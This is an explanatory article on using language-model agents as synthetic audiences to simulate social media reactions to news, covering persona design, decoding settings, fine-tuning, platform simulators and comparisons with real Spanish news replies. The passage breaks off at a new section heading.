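# Synthetic audiences: simulating social media reactions to news with language models, and the risks of using them

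## What a synthetic audience is and why people build one

A synthetic audience is a set of language-model agents that each simulate a different social media user reacting to the same content. A language model is a program that writes by predicting text, like the one that runs ChatGPT. Researchers build synthetic audiences to study how people respond to news online, and some publishers and advertisers use them as a cheap first round of market research.

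In *Let Silence Speak*, Nan, Sheng and colleagues (2024) had a language model comment on news items in the role of thirty invented users, who differed in gender, age and education. One item reported that yogurt, contrary to common belief, does not improve digestion. One invented user thanks the source ("Knowledge received!") and resolves to be more careful about diet. Another admits to having believed in yogurt and recommends paying attention to food pairing. A third promises to forward the item to everyone so that nobody else falls for the myth. The real comments printed beside these are much shorter. One person had never heard this before, and another wrote "Really?"

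The three generated replies show that a model can write something a person might write about yogurt. Nobody can tell from the replies alone whether they also show how a young woman without a degree, or a crowd of readers, would react to the news.

### How a model comes to write a reply

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the words picked. The model learned to assign these probabilities from a large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Because the picks are random, the same request can produce different replies. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely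 words, and Nan and colleagues set it at or near 1 to get varied comments.

Conditioning means giving the model information about the user or community it is to imitate, which changes what is to the right of the bar in that formula. The information can be a description, a sample of past posts, or both. A written description of the user is called a persona. One persona in *DELL*, a misinformation detection system by Wan, Feng and colleagues (2024), describes a Hispanic woman aged 18 to 29 who is a college graduate and a Republican, has a middling family income, and is "probably registered to vote". Seven such attributes, with two to five values each, allow 1,620 different users. Combining attributes this way does not guarantee that such a person could exist. For example, the thirty profiles of Nan and colleagues cover every combination of their three attributes, so two of them are college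 graduates under 17.

An agent is a language model with a role and a set of possible actions. One agent in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) is Alex, a 34-year-old nurse who is eager for new ideas and reluctant to cooperate or trust others. The model receives a text prompt containing this persona, a recent memory and a feed of other users' posts. It must then choose one action: post, reply, like, follow, unfollow or pass. Many synthetic audiences are simpler, with agents that each comment once on a news item and do nothing else.

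Instruction tuning is extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, usually politely and safely. It makes a request such as "reply as this nurse would" easy to use, but it also makes realistic replies harder to get. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) warn that such training leaves models more polite, articulate and respectful than the users of real platforms. Their prompt explicitly permitted the agents to swear, threaten, lie and make personal attacks. In preliminary tests for *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents*, Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that some models often avoided replying to sensitive news, so they used variants that refuse less.

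Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case real posts and replies. Buitrago López and colleagues used 16,567 post-reply pairs, mostly to make the models write less like assistants and more like Spanish readers. Unlike a prompt, which changes only the text the model works from, fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that it assigns different probabilities even to the same prompt.

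### What people use them for

It is hard to study how a platform's design shapes conversation, because companies control the platforms, outsiders get less and less data, and an experiment that steers people into hostile arguments may harm them. Törnberg and colleagues add that trials on individual users miss the many exchanges among users from which public debate arises. Social scientists have long used agent-based models instead, which are computer simulations in which many simple agents affect one another. Those agents follow fixed rules and cannot hold a conversation, but language models can. Supporters also point to scale and cost, while sceptics doubt that a model can stand in for human subjects. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes both positions and argues for using simulations only where researchers can justify their validity.

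The same method can test a change to a platform before anyone makes it. Törnberg and colleagues based the personas of 500 agents on respondents to a 2020 US election survey, showed them real headlines from one day in July 2020, and ran the same agents under three feeds. The first ranked popular posts from accounts the agent followed, the second ranked popular posts from everybody, and the third promoted posts that had likes from the opposing party. The researchers wanted a range of possible outcomes to guide later studies, rather than a recreation of real conversations. That aim is more modest than prediction and easier to defend. Other teams have similarly run agents under different moderation rules.

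A third use is detecting false news. Detection programs often analyze the comments as well as the article, since doubt or mockery among readers is a clue that a story is false. But a new story has no comments, and an older one has comments only from people who like to comment. When Nan and colleagues had a model guess what kinds of people the real commenters were, the commenters on an average item covered 7 of the 30 user types in one dataset and 3 of the 30 in another. Wan and colleagues point out that platforms may also delete malicious comments. Generated comments can fill these gaps. To catch false stories early, *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) simulates how a story would circulate, using agents whose personas come from real comments.

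The yogurt replies served this purpose. The detector wrongly classed the item as false when it had only the real comments, but classed it correctly when it also had the generated ones. So a generated comment can help a detector without resembling anything readers actually wrote.

Publishers and advertisers mostly want to see how an audience might react to something before they release it. *Making better decisions with synthetic audiences* (Waddell and Swanson, 2025), a presentation for newsrooms, describes agents that take the view of a particular segment of the audience and show how it might respond to content. *The Times* of London has used a synthetic audience to help name a business podcast, according to Digiday's trade-press explainer *WTF are synthetic audiences?* *Mirror* (2026), a tool from Northwestern University's Knight Lab, simulates how different groups might respond to a piece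 of journalism before it is published. The open-source program MiroFish, which its developers advertise as an engine for "Predicting Anything", takes breaking news or a draft policy and simulates thousands of agents discussing it.

Practitioners tend to be more cautious than that slogan suggests. In *Synthetic audiences*, the consultant Khalil Cassimally advises newsrooms to use the method "to narrow, never to decide", because simulated readers can rank options and raise objections but cannot show a publisher how much real readers would pay. Cynthia Vega of the research company Kantar told Digiday about asking a simulated consumer whether it drank alcohol in the morning. It said yes, and when questioned further explained that a wedding or a work event might fall in the morning. The logic is sound, but Vega observed that a person answering quickly would not have included such a case.

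The people who offer these tools quote high accuracy figures. Waddell and Swanson cite 85 percent from earlier research, and Knight Lab lists as an open question whether that figure would hold for local news. Such a percentage means little unless readers know what the researchers compared.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

The weakest claim is plausibility, meaning that a single generated reply looks like something a person might write. It is also the easiest to check, because someone only has to read the reply. The review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) covered 35 simulation papers, 15 of which relied only on this kind of subjective judgement.

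Some researchers use another language model to judge the generated comments. In *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (2026), a model rated 500 generated comments and 500 real ones on how well each fitted the user's profile and the news. The generated comments scored higher overall. Real people write comments such as "Really?", which reveal nothing about their age or schooling and barely mention the story. A scale on which such comments score low cannot measure how closely generated comments resemble real ones.

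Distributional fidelity is the stronger claim that a whole set of generated replies has the same mix of sentiment, hostility, topics and wording as the real set. Suppose a railway company raises its fares after a month of cancelled trains, and ten people reply. Seven are angry, two make jokes and one defends the company. A model then produces ten fluent, courteous replies that hope for better service and acknowledge rising costs. Each would pass as a patient commuter's reply, but the set contains no anger, so an editor or official who relied on it would expect a calm reception.

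Generated comments can differ from real ones in ways other than being too polite. For a false story about a tutor's misconduct with pupils, Nan and colleagues print real comments that are all jokes and generated ones that express shock and demand punishment. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) found that naming an online community in the prompt brought models closer to that community's usual range of attitudes, but most of the gain vanished for reactions to particular stories. A claim that a synthetic audience matches the real distribution of reactions therefore has to specify which replies it covers, such as those to one story or those from a whole year.

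Individual fidelity means that the model reproduces what a particular user replied to a particular item. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the model a user's persona, history and current situation, using only information available before the user responded, and score its prediction against the actual response.

The railway example shows how different this is from getting the mix right. If the model writes seven angry replies, two jokes and one defence, and these are assigned at random to ten agents that stand for the ten real people, the mix is perfect, but on average only 5.4 of the agents have the tone of the person they represent (7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1). Making every agent angry would raise that to seven out of ten but remove the jokes and the defence from the mix, so neither measure can replace the other.

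Detectability is how accurately people or a trained classifier can tell generated replies from human ones. If half the replies are generated, a judge who gets 50 percent right is doing no better than guessing. A model can do well on the other tests and poorly on this one, or the reverse. It might correctly predict that a certain commuter would be furious, but write the reply with punctuation so tidy that readers can tell it was generated. Or it might write ten angry replies that fool every reader, although the real thread was full of jokes. The result also depends on the judge, since a classifier trained on thousands of examples may pick up habits of wording that no human reader notices.

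Which of these a synthetic audience needs depends on its job. Someone rehearsing an announcement needs the right mix for that announcement, while a false-news detector may need no fidelity at all, only comments that improve its verdicts. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) frames the general question as whether a simulation is adequate for a given purpose. It objects to the common practice of showing that single agents are believable and then treating the whole simulation as validated. Believable agents are not enough for a study exploring what a new feed might do, because the outcome depends on how they influence one another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) accepts such exploratory work only under certain conditions, including that the pattern must still appear after a rerun with different random choices, a rewording of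 the prompt and a change of model.

### Simulated and posted replies

The replies discussed so far are research outputs in a dataset, and anyone who consults it knows that a model wrote them. Someone could also take the third yogurt reply, the one that promises to warn everyone, and post it from an account with an invented name and a stranger's photograph. The same text would then deceive readers, because it would present a person who does not exist and an opinion that nobody holds. A scientist who posts generated replies as real people's to see what happens deceives readers just as a propagandist would. A reply clearly labeled as machine-written does not mislead anyone about its author.

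Three overlapping terms for such deception recur in the literature. Fake engagement, the broadest in everyday use, means comments, likes, shares or follows that someone produces to make content look more popular or more disputed than it is. An example is a restaurant owner buying a hundred likes. Astroturfing is an organised campaign disguised as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people, as when a company arranges for dozens of apparent local residents to praise its new quarry. An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. It may use astroturfing and fake engagement, but also forged documents or a news site with a concealed owner.

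Buitrago López and colleagues, who generated their replies for offline evaluation, warn that coordinated accounts posting such text can inflate apparent consensus and distort people's sense of public opinion. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* argues more broadly that language models and autonomous agents give influence campaigns new scale and precision. Only some of the tests of realism matter for this kind of misuse. Someone faking public opinion needs replies that are plausible and hard to detect, but doesn't need them to match the true mix of opinion. The ten courteous railway replies would mislead the company's planners about their passengers, but they would suit a press office that wanted the fare rise to look popular.

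## How researchers build agents that reply to news

A basic synthetic audience needs a set of news items, a set of invented users, a prompt that combines one user with one item, and a model that writes the reply. Buitrago López and colleagues, at the University of Murcia in Spain, document each of these parts. Their pipeline is convenient to follow before turning to agents that also talk to one another, because their agents only reply once to a news item.

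### From a news item to a reply

The news came from Hatemedia, a collection of 348,123 public reactions to five Spanish outlets, including *El País* and *ABC*, in January 2021. Slightly more than half are comments on the outlets' websites, and the rest are replies on X. The team kept only the reactions it could match to an article by web address, which left 58,555 replies to 5,631 news items. That is about a sixth of the collection and roughly ten replies per item. The benchmark is therefore limited to one country, one month, and the articles that could be matched.

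The invented users come from the group's earlier simulator, which Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation*. The simulator draws an age from statistics on internet users, then a job that fits the age (teenagers are students, older people are retired), then up to five interests at random from a fixed list. It also draws a high or low value for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). One such user is Bob, a 45-year-old engineer who is conscientious and neurotic and likes politics and science.

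The prompt has two parts. One tells the model that it is playing a fictional social media user in a research simulation, and lists the user's name, gender, age, occupation, education, traits and interests. The other contains the text of the news item and a request for a short reply in Spanish, in a conversational style that suits the user's personality.

Small changes to the prompt's wording can steer the whole set of replies. The Murcia prompt permits emotions "such as enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt, or surprise" but doesn't list anger. It also calls for plausible human bias, including confirmation bias, the habit of welcoming news that fits what one already believes. Bob's profile includes an interest in politics but no beliefs or political leaning, so the model has to make up an opinion for him before it can make him biased. Safety-trained models also often refuse to write as hostile users,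 which distorts the data.

The decoding settings control how the software picks each word. The team set the temperature, *T*, at 0.7. The software raises each candidate word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A *T* of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower value shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. A second setting, top-p, excludes the least likely words. With top-p at 0.9, the software ranks the words from most to least likely, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least 90 percent, and picks only from that list.

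Suppose a reply begins "My train was", and the model gives "late" a probability of 50 percent, "cancelled" 30, "fine" 15 and "imaginary" 5. A temperature of 0.7 changes these to 59, 28, 11 and 2 percent. The top two add up to 87 percent, which is below the top-p threshold, so top-p also keeps "fine". It drops "imaginary", so the model can no longer produce the sarcastic reply. Rescaling the remaining probabilities gives "late" 60 percent, "cancelled" 29 and "fine" 11.

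Other teams used different values. Wan and colleagues used 0.6 for the model that wrote most of their comments, while Nan and colleagues stayed close to 1. One synthetic audience's comments may therefore be more varied than another's for reasons unrelated to their personas.

Finally, the Murcia team had each model write as many replies to an item as the item had really received, so an article with 23 comments got 23 from each model. The team matched the totals only to keep heavily discussed articles from counting for more in one set than in the other, and did not pair simulated users with real ones. This is sensible for comparing text, but it means the simulation doesn't predict how many replies an item will get. Each agent also sees only the news item, whereas a real commenter may have been answering an earlier commenter.

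### Fine-tuning, and why some news must stay out of it

Buitrago López and colleagues ran everything with five models as released and again after fine-tuning them. They took the training examples from a part of Hatemedia set aside for this purpose and from more than five million Spanish records on the social network Bluesky. After removing duplicates and balancing the sources, they had 54,000 entries. A language model then guessed a user profile and a topic for each one, and a quality filter kept 16,567. The researchers call these post-reply pairs, but their diagram of the process labels 9,777 as posts and the other 6,790 as replies.

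During training, the model receives a profile and a message in the same format as the final prompt, and software adjusts the model to make the real text that followed more probable. The team used low-rank adaptation, a method that takes little computing power. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers. The team ran through the training examples twice.

The articles and replies used for the final comparison must be kept out of the training data. Otherwise the model could memorise what readers wrote under a particular article and reproduce it, which would look like good simulation. The Murcia team excluded these articles and replies, but some of the training replies still came from the same outlets in the same month, so the comparison does not test the model on unfamiliar outlets or a different month.

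Two other steps are somewhat questionable. The profiles in the training data are a model's guesses about who wrote each text, so what the fine-tuned model learns about how engineers or pensioners write is partly that other model's stereotype. The filter kept only examples in which the reply was close enough in meaning to the post, so it may have removed replies such as "Really?" to a story about interest rates, though such replies are common.

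### Telling the model whom to play

Demographic labels are the easiest way to describe a user, because they need no data about real people and a researcher can produce thousands in a second. Researchers who use them assume that traits such as age, gender and education shape how someone reacts to a story, and that the model can predict how. Wan and colleagues chose each value of an attribute with equal probability, which covers many viewpoints but produces a population unlike any real one. Some evidence suggests that labels leave a lot out. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection*, the 2026 study of false news in unfamiliar subject areas, compared labels of this kind with profiles learned from user data, and the learned profiles were substantially better at predicting whether a user would engage with a news item.

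Surveys let researchers base agents on real respondents instead of invented combinations of traits. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, show how much then depends on how researchers turn the answers into personas. They built agents from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters that Törnberg and colleagues had used in 2023. Respondents had rated parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. Following earlier work, they translated a rating of 90 or more as "You love" that group, and 10 or less as "You hate" it. The agents then read a feed, reposted or shared news, and decided whom to follow.

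The researchers removed statements about the agents' loves and hates, their party, and their 2020 vote, one kind at a time. Everything else about the simulated platform stayed fixed, and the agents kept their general ideology and the problems they considered most important. With full personas, the network split almost completely by party. Without the partisan statements, the share of links across party lines approached that in real Twitter networks, such as one of US legislators in which 21.5 percent of links cross party lines. Deleting the statements only from the public biography that other agents see made little difference, so the split came from the agent's own prompt. Adding non-political tastes such as wine or podcasts did not reduce it.

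The team's possible explanation, which it has not proved, is that survey respondents have to take a position on everything, and their answers don't record how much they care. Someone who rates a party at 5 may not think about it for weeks, but an agent's prompt includes "You hate" that party at every decision. No version of the personas matched all the real-world benchmarks. Still, when any simulation finds polarisation among survey-based agents, a few sentences in the personas may have caused it.

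A biography is richer than a list of answers, but a person or a model has to write it. In the 2025 Murcia simulator, a model invents a backstory of 150 to 300 words from the other attributes, which adds detail but no new information about real people. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) bases its biographies on real users. The prompt for writing them covers the person's beliefs, allies and opponents, tone, and style of argument. It also includes an example of a vague, disengaged user, presumably to keep the model from giving everybody firm convictions. The method still relies on the summary keeping whatever will matter for the next story. For example, a biography may mention someone's strong views on immigration but omit that the person always jokes about football.

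Researchers can give the model a user's past posts instead of a summary of the user. The model then has to infer a pattern from these examples, on the assumption that the user will keep posting in the same way. This suits active users and familiar subjects. It can't represent people who read but never post, and old posts may not help much with a new kind of event. Researchers test user by user how well posts and biographies predict an individual's replies.

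Many designs mix these sources. Zhao and colleagues' prompt for one dataset combines a persona, the user's own profile text, follower counts, the article, its date and the thread so far. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues based each agent's political leaning, usual toxicity and activity on Italian tweets about the 2022 election. Their activity score is log(1 + *n*) / log(1 + *N*), capped at 1, where *n* is the user's number of posts and *N* is the number of posts that only the busiest 0.5% of users exceed. If *N* were 1,000, a user with 30 posts would score about 0.5. The logarithm keeps a few very busy accounts from dominating the simulation, but it also understates how much more those accounts post than others.

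The shortest way to describe an audience is to name its community. Wen and colleagues gave the model either no information about the audience, the name of a Reddit forum such as r/UpliftingNews, or the name with the forum's description of itself and an instruction to think through the community's values first. Relying on the name assumes that a forum has a typical reaction and that the model's training data included enough of the forum. The model may also take the name at face value, even though a forum for uplifting news may respond to a particular uplifting story with scorn.

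### Replies to replies

In the designs described so far, agents do not interact with each other. Wan and colleagues added conversation to DELL in 2024 by asking the model to comment on the news, reply to the last comment in a chain, or pick the chain that its simulated user would most like to join. Repeating these requests produces a branching discussion under each article.

The generated discussions had a slightly different shape from real ones. Their diameter, the largest number of steps between any two messages, averaged about 6, compared with 2.6 to 5.5 in three collections of real discussions. Changing two settings of the procedure reduced it to 3.3, so the length of a simulated argument reflects the settings more than the agents.

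However, the discussions were only extra evidence for the misinformation classifier, so a realistic shape was not the goal. Wan and colleagues scored the classifier by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives each category equal weight. On two sets of true and false stories, DELL scored 0.82 and 0.93, against 0.80 and 0.89 for the best competing method. The improvement of "up to 16.8%" in the paper's abstract comes from a different task, recognising propaganda techniques.

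In GenFEND, a detector that Nan and colleagues built in the same year, thirty invented users comment separately and do not reply to one another. The software groups the comments by the users' gender, age and education, averages each group, and measures how much the groups disagree. Adding this to a classifier that used only the article raised its accuracy from 76.3 to 79.4 percent on Chinese posts and from 82.6 to 85.8 percent on English celebrity news. Thirty comments from thirty user types helped more than thirty comments from ten types.

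The paper also reports that generated comments beat real ones in almost every comparison within this system, but the test favoured comments made to fit its thirty categories. Real commenters filled only a few of these categories, and the team entered blank text for the rest. Both systems are two years old and used models that newer ones have long overtaken. In *Structure-aware Propagation Generation with Large Language Models for Fake News Detection*, Chen, Wei and colleagues worked on the weakness in the shape of the discussions by having models generate threads that follow the structure of real ones.

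### One agent's turn on a simulated platform

Platform simulators put agents in an environment that changes as they act. On each turn, an agent receives a feed, the simulator selects an action, the model writes any text the action requires, and the software updates the information the agent will have on its next turn. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) is a widely reused program of this kind, with posts, comments, likes, shares and follows like those on X.

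Researchers first choose what appears in an agent's feed. Y Social can fill it with random posts, the newest posts, the most popular ones, or mainly posts from accounts the agent follows. It takes real news from more than 600 online news feeds, but the agent sees only the headline and a summary, as many real readers do. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) used Y Social to imitate a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit. They ranked posts by the sum of likes and dislikes, so a widely disliked post rose as fast as a popular one. An agent that opened a thread saw at most three earlier messages.

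Timing can matter as much as ranking. In Zhang, Lian and colleagues' *TrendSim* (2024), agents visit a trending story over a period of up to 16 hours. Visits grow exponentially at first, then more slowly until they peak, and then tail off. Early visitors leave comments that later visitors read, and likes determine which comments stay near the top. Simulators in which all agents act in fixed rounds don't capture these effects of timing.

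Designers disagree most about how an agent's action should be chosen. Rossetti and colleagues want the model to choose, but they prompt it to "Select a word randomly" from a list of actions. A random pick reveals little about what a shy pensioner, for example, would do, and a language model's random picks may not be evenly spread. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, the model sees the persona and feed when it chooses, and it may take no action. The 2025 Murcia simulator leaves the choice entirely to a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each next action based on the current one. If an agent is reading, the table might give a 70 percent chance of reading on, 20 percent of liking and 10 percent of replying. There are separate tables for debaters, socializers, advanced users and lurkers (people who mostly read), and each agent's probabilities are adjusted for personality and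 some random noise. Anyone can inspect such a table, but its probabilities don't depend on the news, so a lurker is no more likely to comment on a war than on a recipe.

The model writes comments much as it does in the single-reply pipeline, but with more context. Y Social's comment prompt includes the conversation, a 200-character limit, advice to avoid excessive politeness, and an instruction that a comment "MUST contribute to the conversation", which many real comments don't do.

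A model's training data also contains nothing about later events, so retrieval-augmented designs search for current articles and put extracts in the prompt. Shimadzu, Utsuro and Kitayama (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Simulacra*, tried this with discussions of the Bank of Japan and the baseball player Shohei Ohtani. In one version, all agents received the same three search results. In another, each agent searched a Japanese news site itself, and its persona determined how many searches it made and how much it read. Judges found single posts about Ohtani less natural when agents did their own searches, but they rated whole threads from this version the most natural on both topics. Threads from agents with identical information were rated the least natural, possibly because those agents had little new to tell each other.

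At the end of an agent's turn, some simulators update its memory. The 2025 Murcia simulator keeps an agent's latest actions in full. When that store fills up, a model condenses part of it into short summaries, and the software later retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the current topic. TrendSim instead updates the agent's emotion, its opinion of the story and its trust in society after each interaction. The agents of Tomašević and colleagues have no memory, so the server gives them the thread and their current interests each time. This takes less computation, but it may be one reason why the same pairs of agents interacted again less often than pairs of users did on the real forum.

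These platforms can produce totals that look right. Across 30 simulated months, Tomašević and colleagues matched Voat's numbers of users, new posts and daily visitors closely. But they had set the population's size, growth and posting rates using other months of the same forum, which explains much of the match. The simulation also produced too many comments and threads that were too long. Composta and colleagues found that their agents formed a plausible network but varied less in tone than real users, and that changing the model, the feed or the starting network made little difference. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses agents with a similar set of actions, including likes, comments, reposts and follows, to test changes to a feed.

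### From a headline to a thread

An imaginary run shows where the simulation's designer makes decisions. The headline is "Rail company raises fares after month of cancelled trains", and the simulated users are three from the 2025 Murcia paper: Bob, the engineer, whose type is debater; Emma, a 33-year-old designer and socializer interested in culture and sport; and George, a 68-year-old retiree and lurker interested in health and history. By choosing these three, the simulation's designer has left out students and railway staff, and none of the profiles includes how often the user takes a train.

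Bob goes first and sees the headline with a short summary. Debaters like him comment often, and this time the software selects a comment from the table of probabilities. The model writes, "A month of cancellations and then a fare rise. Publish the punctuality figures before you ask for more money." The software saves this to Bob's memory and adds it to the feed. Emma sees the story with Bob's comment beneath it and answers, "Figures won't get me to the match on Saturday. I'd pay extra for a train that exists." George reads both comments and doesn't reply. On Bob's next turn, the prompt contains his first comment and Emma's answer, and he replies that she would be paying extra for a train that doesn't exist.

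The result is a sardonic thread of three messages by two people, and most of it could easily have been different. If Emma had posted first, Bob would have been replying to a joke. With a limit of 40 characters, his demand for figures would not have fit, and the model might have written "Pay more for what?" instead. If the instructions had called for confirmation bias, he might have blamed the government or the unions, and the model would have picked which. If the designer had required everybody to reply once, George would have had to say something, perhaps that fares always go up and he takes the bus.

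George's silence matters more as the audience grows. An audience of 100 agents might have 10 debaters who each have a 40 percent chance of commenting on the story, 20 socializers with a 30 percent chance, and 70 lurkers with a 5 percent chance. On average they write 4 + 6 + 3.5 = 13.5 comments, and lurkers write about a quarter of them. If every agent must comment once, lurkers write 70 percent. If lurkers are milder than debaters, the second set of comments will be milder too, although the model and the personas are the same. That would help Nan and colleagues, who wanted to hear from people who never comment, but it would mislead someone trying to forecast the comment section.

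## Comparing generated and real replies to the same news

The most direct test of a synthetic audience is to give it news that real people have already commented on and compare the two sets of comments. Two teams published large tests like this in 2026. Buitrago López and colleagues compared 58,555 real replies to Spanish news with the same number from each of five models. Wen and colleagues used Reddit comments on COVID-19 news, and also checked whether a model's replies to a single story matched the real reaction. Most models in the Spanish study wrote replies that were more positive than the real ones, while those in the Reddit study were more negative.

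The five models in the Spanish study are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. They are Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All are small by current standards, with between 7 and 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### Hate speech

Human annotators classed 4.03 percent of the real reactions as hateful. The models, as released, wrote almost no hate speech. Out of 58,555 replies each, the larger Mistral wrote six hateful ones, Llama and Qwen3 one each, and the smaller Mistral and GPT-OSS none. Where necessary, the team had switched to versions that refuse less, so refusals alone don't explain the result. The researchers suspect instruction tuning, safety training and their own prompt, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

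People labelled the real reactions, but a classifier labelled the generated ones. In a test on real reactions, the classifier found only 46 percent of the hateful ones, so it may have missed some hate speech that the models wrote. But if 4.03 percent of a model's replies had been hateful, or about 2,360 replies, the classifier would have flagged about 1,080 of them at that rate. To flag only six, it would have had to miss more than 99.7 percent. It may well do worse on generated text than on real text, but it is very unlikely to do that much worse.

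The weakness matters more for the fine-tuned models. After fine-tuning, the classifier flagged 2.59 percent of Qwen3's replies and 5.50 percent of the smaller Mistral's, while the other three models stayed below 0.05 percent. Measured against 4.03 percent, Qwen3 falls short and Mistral overshoots by about the same amount. But the classifier also raises false alarms. Its published test results imply that it flags about 0.87 percent of harmless reactions. In a set with 4.03 percent hate speech, it would flag

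0.0403 × 0.459 + 0.9597 × 0.0087 ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percent. By that yardstick Qwen3 is almost exactly right, and Mistral writes about twice as much hate speech as it should. The correction assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on generated replies as on real ones, which is doubtful, since it flagged far fewer than 0.87 percent of the untuned models' replies. Running it on the real replies as well would have made the comparison fair.

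The fine-tuning data may also have influenced these figures. Of the 16,567 training examples, 977 (5.9 percent) were hate speech, because the team deliberately included kinds of messages that such models rarely generate. The smaller Mistral's output ended up close to that share. However, three models were fine-tuned on the same examples and hardly changed, so the mix of examples alone doesn't determine the result.

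Another problem is that the 4.03 percent comes from 337,807 reactions in the larger collection, not from the 58,555 replies to the matched articles. If the matched articles attracted somewhat more or less hate speech, a different fine-tuned model might come closest to the real rate, but the untuned models would still be far from it.

### Sentiment

The team ran the same sentiment classifier on both sets. It rated 62.6 percent of the real reactions negative, 28.6 percent neutral and 8.7 percent positive. For the same news, it rated 93.1 percent of GPT-OSS's replies and 63.5 percent of Qwen3's positive. The larger Mistral's replies were slightly more negative than the real ones, at 70.8 percent. With the same prompt and personas, a newsroom would therefore expect a warm reception if it tested a story on GPT-OSS and a cold one if it used the larger Mistral.

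To summarise such differences in one number, the researchers used the L1 deviation, which adds up the gaps in the three categories and ignores their direction. For untuned Qwen3, which wrote 27.88 percent negative, 8.67 percent neutral and 63.45 percent positive replies, it is

|62.63 − 27.88| + |28.63 − 8.67| + |8.74 − 63.45| = 34.75 + 19.96 + 54.71 = 109.42.

Half of this total, about 55 percent, is the share of Qwen3's replies that would have to change category to match the real mix. A program that wrote only negative replies would score 74.7, better than untuned Qwen3 and much better than GPT-OSS at 168.7.

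All five untuned models wrote too few neutral replies, between 4 and 18 percent, whereas real readers often just add a fact or ask a question. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it encouraged the agents to express emotions and match their tone to a personality.

Fine-tuning reduced the smaller Mistral's deviation from 62.1 to 10.3 and Qwen3's from 109.4 to 16.9. It turned GPT-OSS from far too positive to too negative, with 79.6 percent of its replies negative. Llama and the larger Mistral barely changed.

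### The range of replies

Generated replies can match the sentiment of real ones without saying anything that readers said. The team therefore also used MAUVE, a measure from the paper *MAUVE* (2021) that compares collections of text on a scale from 0 to 1. Software turns each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. It sorts the real and generated replies together into clusters, then calculates what share of the real replies (*P*) and what share of the generated replies (*Q*) fall in each cluster.

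A generated set can contain kinds of replies that people don't write, or lack kinds that they do. MAUVE penalises both errors by comparing each set with a mixture of the two, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The distance from *P* to the mixture is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P*|*R*) = Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ / *R*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the clusters. It is zero when *P* and *R* are identical, and it grows when many real replies fall in clusters that are rare in the mixture. The distance from *Q* works the same way. For each λ, the software plots a point with the coordinates exp(−*c* KL(*Q*|*R*)) and exp(−*c* KL(*P*|*R*)), where *c* is a constant, usually 5. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points form a curve, and the area under the curve is the MAUVE score.

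Identical sets score 1. If no cluster contains both real and generated replies, the coordinates become (1 − λ)⁵ and λ⁵, and the area is about 0.004. The untuned models scored between 0.007 and 0.014, which, with the usual constant, is barely above the score for sets that share no clusters.

Scores published elsewhere are a poor guide to what counts as a good score here. According to documentation from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the original paper reported scores of 0.88 to 0.94, but those were for long passages of web text. MAUVE's own documentation recommends comparing models under identical settings because the absolute score means less. The Spanish study allows this comparison because all its models replied to the same news. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning.

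| Model | Replies flagged as hateful (%) | L1 deviation in sentiment | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.002 → 0.010 | 39.6 → 39.2 | 0.010 → 0.011 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0 → 5.50 | 62.1 → 10.3 | 0.009 → 0.182 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 0.010 → 0.041 | 36.0 → 37.1 | 0.008 → 0.010 |
| Qwen3, 7 billion | 0.002 → 2.59 | 109.4 → 16.9 | 0.007 → 0.143 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 0 → 0.015 | 168.7 → 33.9 | 0.014 → 0.013 |
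| Perfect match | 4.03 | 0 | 1 |

Only two of the five models improved much on MAUVE, and even their scores remained far from 1. A better sentiment score can also mislead. After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS's replies were more negative, like those of real readers, but also more repetitive. The share of four-word sequences that were distinct fell from 81 percent to 19 percent.

After fine-tuning, the smaller Mistral model did better than the larger one on sentiment and MAUVE, so a larger model is not always a better stand-in for an audience. But the study can't show how well far larger commercial models would do, or whether they would need fine-tuning.

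### Right about the community, wrong about the story

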